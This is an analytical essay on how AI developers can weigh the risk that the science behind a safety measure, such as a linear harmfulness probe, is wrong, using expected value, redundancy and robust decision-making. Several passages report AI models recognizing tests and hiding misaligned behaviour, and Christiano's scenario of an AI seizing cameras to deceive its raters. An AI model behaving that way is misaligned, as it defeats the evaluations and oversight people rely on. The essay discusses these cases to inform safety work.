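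Ignoring the possibility of scientific error is worse. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the main analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10^-40. The chance that an assumption behind that estimate is wrong must be far greater than 10^-40.

Critics also object that a calculation is useless if nobody can measure P(not-A). *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that risk managers usually have to work with contested expert estimates, and that doing nothing is also a choice. It compares warnings about AI with engineers' warnings before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster.

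One objection to this argument is that it would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible mechanism for this, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel out. This reply doesn't cover activities for which someone can describe a mechanism, however far-fetched. The objection matters less for AI because, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* points out, the probabilities of disaster that people give are far from tiny.

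Safety assessments are still useful despite this argument, because they can include a second, independent line of reasoning that covers the case where the first one fails. In the black hole analysis, the first step was that current theory predicts any tiny black holes would evaporate. If they didn't evaporate, they could be dangerous only if they also lost their electric charge quickly, which theory makes unlikely. If they did lose it quickly, cosmic rays should already have produced black holes that destroyed many of the dense stars astronomers can still see.

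Ord and colleagues thought their correction mattered mainly for very low risks. If a report gives a 10 percent risk, a tiny chance of a flaw hardly changes it. But in a young science the chance of a flaw may not be tiny. They recommend estimating it in three parts: whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built on it fits the case, and whether the calculations are correct. Suppose a developer is 95 percent sure that harmfulness is linearly readable. Given that, the developer is 90 percent sure that test attacks resemble real ones, and is also 99 percent sure that the probe's code has no serious bug. The chance that all of this is right is

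0.95 × 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.85

The argument for the probe therefore has a 15 percent chance of failing somewhere, three times what the developer would estimate by thinking only about the theory.

### How often well-supported science is overturned

In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan argued that history gives us reason to expect today's successful theories to fail. Scientists have rejected many theories that made successful predictions, including the theories that heat is a fluid called caloric and that light travels through an ether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* calls this argument the pessimistic induction and traces it to the 1890s, when Leo Tolstoy made a similar case.

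A list of rejected theories doesn't provide a failure rate, because it leaves out the theories that scientists kept. John Norton, a philosopher of science, adds in *Realism* that anyone who relies on this induction from past failures discounts the present evidence for every science without examining any of it. His objection is more useful to a developer, because the evidence that matter consists of atoms is far better than the evidence that a particular model stores harmfulness as a direction, and it would be absurd to discount both by the same amount.

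History also supports an optimistic induction, which the physiologist Charles Richet proposed in 1895. Two scientists had written in 1823 that nobody would ever isolate the colouring matter of blood, and about forty years later others had done it. Richet meant this as encouragement, but it is less encouraging for anyone relying on a safety measure that works only as long as a model or an attacker can't do a particular thing.

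Kyle Stanford's argument from unconceived alternatives is harder to answer. Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals, which works only if they have thought of the true theory. Stanford argues that they have repeatedly failed to do so. Darwin, for instance, supposed that particles from all over a parent's body carried its traits to its offspring. He did not consider that parent and offspring might resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material.

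This has already happened on a small scale in AI research. The first study of the Othello-playing model did not test the better explanation, which was that the model stored the pieces linearly as "mine" and "yours".

None of this gives a percentage that a developer can use. The theories in Laudan's examples had succeeded for decades, whereas researchers have studied most claims about large language models for only a few years, often on models that few people still use. That justifies doubting these claims more than mature physics. But claims about networks can be much narrower than the theories Laudan discussed. A claim about one feature at one layer of one model takes an afternoon to test, and it can be true even if the general theory that led to it is false.

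### What survives when a theory falls

Scientists often keep a theory's equations after rejecting its account of the world. In the 1820s Augustin Fresnel derived formulas for how light reflects from a surface, picturing light as a vibration in an elastic ether. For light that strikes glass head-on, the share reflected is

((n − 1)/(n + 1))²

where n is the refractive index of the glass. For ordinary glass n is about 1.5, which gives 4 percent. Maxwell's theory of electromagnetic fields replaced the ether but kept Fresnel's formulas, so a lens maker who used them had nothing to correct.

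Henri Poincaré argued in 1900 that such relations are what we really learn from science. John Worrall revived the idea in 1989 under the name structural realism, as a way to accept both the success of science and its record of discarded theories, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*. The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann had already noted that if history gives us reason to doubt hypotheses, it gives us reason to doubt equations too, unless someone can show that the equations last.

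When a theory is corrected, the part that survives may not be the part a decision needs, and people usually find out afterwards which part survived. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) corrected the advice in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) on how to divide computing power between model size and training data. The finding that loss falls smoothly with scale held up, but anyone who had followed the 2020 advice had trained models on too little data.

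Engineers have a more practical reply, that working devices keep working when a theory falls. In 1824 Sadi Carnot showed that the best possible efficiency of a heat engine depends only on its hottest and coldest temperatures, although he treated heat as caloric, a fluid that passes through the engine without being used up. In modern terms the limit is 1 − T₂/T₁, where T₁ is the hotter absolute temperature and T₂ the colder. An ideal engine running between 450 and 300 kelvin turns a third of its heat into work and passes the rest to the condenser. Caloric theory predicts that all of the heat reaches the condenser, so an engineer who believed it would have built the condenser too large, which does no harm. The error was also hard to measure, because real engines of the time turned only a few percent of their heat into work.

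After the caloric theory of heat was abandoned, steam engines kept working because the engines stayed the same and the theory's error happened to be on the safe side. A probe on a model with fixed weights is in much the same position as long as users keep sending similar requests. An update changes this, because the developer is then using the old model's probe on a new model. Steam engines also faced nothing like attackers, who look for inputs on which the error is not on the safe side.

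### A choice between two measures

Suppose measure X lets through 1 percent of dangerous actions if a scientific claim holds and 80 percent if it doesn't. Measure Y lets through 10 percent either way. If q is the probability that the claim is false, X lets through an average of 0.01 + 0.79q. X is therefore better only while

q < 0.09 / 0.79 = 0.114

A developer who can use only one measure should choose X if they are 90 percent sure of the claim, and Y if they are 85 percent sure, like the developer of the probe above. The table also shows the result of using both, assuming the measures fail independently of each other both when the claim is true and when it is false.

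| Chance that the claim is false | X alone | Y alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 8.9% | 10% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 16.8% | 10% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 40.5% | 10% | 4.1% |

If the scientific claim behind X has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, adding Y stops a further 8 percent of dangerous actions. That is about nine times the 0.9 percent that a developer who took the claim for granted would expect. The gain would be smaller if Y also depended on the claim in some unnoticed way, as defences often do.

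The developer could also pay for research to settle whether the claim is true, then choose the better measure. That would bring the average down to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 percent, which is far better than using either measure alone without the research, but not as good as using both without it.

So far these figures assume that nobody notices when X stops working. Suppose the developer notices after a month and switches to Y for the rest of the year. If the claim is false, the share let through over the year is then

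(80 + 11 × 10) / 12 = 15.8 percent

and X remains the better first choice until the chance that the claim is false reaches 61 percent. With a reliable alarm and a replacement that is ready to use, a developer can sensibly rely on quite doubtful science. Without them, even a fairly small doubt is enough to rule X out.

### Using the science while it works

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind favours whatever works on today's models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains why the team stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now picks a measurable task that stands in for a real safety problem and tries the simplest methods first.

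Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests because it had become good at recognizing them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, made from a single pair of prompts, the rate rose to about 8 percent. They understood very little of what was happening inside the model. Sparse autoencoders, which had taken the field years of effort, did no better than the vector. The vector itself might have caused some of the misaligned behaviour, but Nanda's team thinks this is unlikely.

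The team had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations, and expected detectors built from them to cope better with unfamiliar inputs. When researchers tested this expectation on practical tasks, it proved mostly wrong. The team's usual measure of progress had not revealed the error. The best argument for pragmatism as a protection against bad science is that people who keep using a theory on real tasks find out sooner if it is wrong. In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Nanda praised probes as simple and effective but called for a portfolio of methods.

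*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, objects to judging interpretability tools by whether they improve a score on a chosen task. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes something like "I should lie now", which could do perfectly on a test and miss real strategic deception. Another reader replied to the DeepMind team that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and that a demand for results within ten years would have ruled those theories out. The team agrees that some researchers should do open-ended science, but thinks too many already prefer it.

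The team admits that its work will be worth less if future AI is very different from language models, though it says the same of nearly all experimental safety research. It expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble current ones. In the example above, this expectation corresponds to a low q. The case for pragmatism is strong where a failure would be noticeable and the developer could still switch to something else. It is much weaker for hidden deception, because the model may have learned to pass the practical test.

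### Spreading effort over scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) considers three scenarios for how hard safety will be, without taking a firm position on which is right. In the optimistic scenario, existing training methods are already mostly enough. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic proposed a portfolio of research that would be useful in all three scenarios, and expected most of the benefit in the intermediate one.

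A simple model shows when a developer should spread effort like this. Suppose a claim has a 90 percent chance of being true, and that some work helps only if it is true and other work only if it is false. Without any work, disaster is certain in either case, and each unit of work halves the chance of disaster in the case where it helps. The table shows the best way to divide the work.

| Total units | Best split (claim true / claim false) | Chance of disaster | Chance if all effort assumes the claim is true |
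|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 / 0 | 21.3% | 21.3% |
| 10 | 7 / 3 | 2.0% | 10.1% |

A developer with three units of effort should spend them all on the likelier case, that the claim is true, because there is still so much to gain there. With ten units, it should spend nearly a third on the possibility that the claim is false, even though the chance of that is only one in ten. A small safety team may therefore be right to concentrate on current science, even though a large company would be wrong to do so.

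The halving is made up, and it doesn't apply to Anthropic's pessimistic scenario, where no amount of technical work helps. In that scenario, Anthropic planned to gather evidence that safety methods fail and to warn governments and other institutions. It also noted that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist, and hoped interpretability would help tell them apart.

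That problem has since become practical. Sonnet 4.5's perfect score could have come from a well-behaved model, and it took work on the model's activations to show that it hadn't. Mythos 5.2's frequent suspicion of being tested makes good behaviour in tests still harder to interpret. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that the AI systems then available posed no imminent concern, but it has since met its own policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. These changes make it more urgent to find out which scenario is real, though they don't settle the question. They also weaken the most easily gathered evidence for the optimistic scenario.

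Expectations for interpretability have changed too. Anthropic's 2023 plan described reverse-engineering networks as a big, risky bet that might one day allow something like a code review of a model. Nanda's team, at a rival company, has since concluded that nearly complete reverse-engineering is still far out of reach. A portfolio of safety measures allows for disappointments like this if its other parts don't depend on the same breakthrough.

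### Designing for the worst case

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, observed that most methods for preventing deception depend on detailed facts about what neural networks learn. In *My research methodology*, a 2021 post, he looked for methods that would work however those facts turned out. He proposes a way of training an AI system, then tries to tell a plausible story in which the training produces a system that strategically deceives people and resists correction. If he finds one, he rejects or repairs the method, even if the story is unlikely to come true.

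One proposal is to train an AI system to predict what cameras will show after each possible action. People rate the predicted videos, and the system chooses plans that lead to highly rated ones. Christiano described how this could fail. If the system has a more accurate model of the world than the raters do, it could find a plan to take over the cameras and show people a fiction that looks better than any real future. He didn't know whether this would happen, but he counted the method as a failure because the story contradicted nothing known about the world.

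This approach can be faster than experiment, because one story of how a method could fail is enough to reject it. It also has the best chance of surviving a change in how developers build AI, because it doesn't depend on current practice. Christiano also counted a method as a failure if it made AI much less competitive, because developers would then use something else.

Christiano put the chance of finding a method with no plausible story of how it would fail at 25 to 50 percent, which some readers thought was far too optimistic. All three examples in the post had problems. Christiano also thought there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only experimental work would matter, and so wanted theoretical and experimental work to proceed in parallel.

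Stanford's problem also applies here. A method could fail in a way nobody has thought of, so not finding a flaw is weaker evidence than a proof that the method can't fail. Christiano expected experiments to turn up surprises even in a method that looked sound on paper. Worst-case design is best understood as an attempt to invent a much better measure Y, and until it succeeds, developers still have to choose among the measures they have.

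### Expected value and robust decisions

Calculating an average requires a figure for q, and engineers may disagree about it so widely that any single figure is arbitrary. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed a method for such cases, called robust decision-making. Analysts test each plan against many possible futures, identify those in which it does badly, and look for a plan that does acceptably in nearly all of them. They can then ask how likely the bad futures would have to be to change the decision.

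Suppose X costs almost nothing to run, while running Y costs as much as the harm from letting through another 3 percent of dangerous actions. A plan's regret is how much worse it does than the best plan would have done in the same future.

| Plan | Total harm and cost if the claim is true | If it is false | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| X alone | 1.0 | 80 | 69 |
| Y alone | 13.0 | 13 | 12 |
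| Both | 3.1 | 11 | 2.1 |

Using both measures has by far the smallest maximum regret. But always minimizing the maximum regret would mean using both even if the claim had a one in a million chance of being false, which would waste money. The break-even probability is more informative. Using both measures is better on average than using X alone when the claim has more than about a 3 percent chance of being false. Two engineers who put that chance at 5 and 40 percent can therefore agree to use both without resolving their disagreement. If Y cost 20 percent instead of 3, the break-even probability would be about 27 percent, and they would have to resolve it.

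Expected value and robust decision-making thus lead to the same choice whenever extra protection is cheap, and most of the dispute is about expensive protection. Averages can also mislead if a very large failure does irreparable damage. Letting through 80 percent of dangerous actions might then be far more than eight times as bad as letting through 10 percent. A developer can allow for this by giving the larger failure more weight, which lowers the break-even point.

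### What the second measure costs

Adding Y can also reduce a model's performance. If it makes the model slow or leads it to refuse too many harmless requests, customers may move to a rival. Suppose the rival has no protection and the claim has a 10 percent chance of being false. Once about 8 percent of the dangerous actions have moved to the rival's model, more of them get through in total than if the developer had used X alone. This can't happen if the rival also uses X, because the customers who leave are no worse protected than they would have been with X alone. The downside of adding Y therefore depends on what other companies do, which is a reason to set minimum standards for all of them.

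Building Y may also weaken protection now, by taking staff away from X. Suppose that for a year the understaffed X lets through 4 percent of dangerous actions instead of 1 percent if the claim is true, and still 80 percent if it is false. If the claim is 90 percent likely to be true, the average share let through that year rises from 8.9 to 11.6 percent. In the second year, when X has its staff back and Y is ready, it falls to 0.9 percent. Building Y therefore reduces the expected harm over the two years, unless the first year's dangerous actions would do at least about three times as much harm as the second year's.

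If models become more dangerous every year, that condition is easy to meet, and starting early on Y is a good investment. But if a company plans to publish its model's weights within the year, a filter on its own servers won't cover the published copies. The company has to either delay publication until it has a measure that stays with the weights when they are copied, or accept the risk of relying on X alone.
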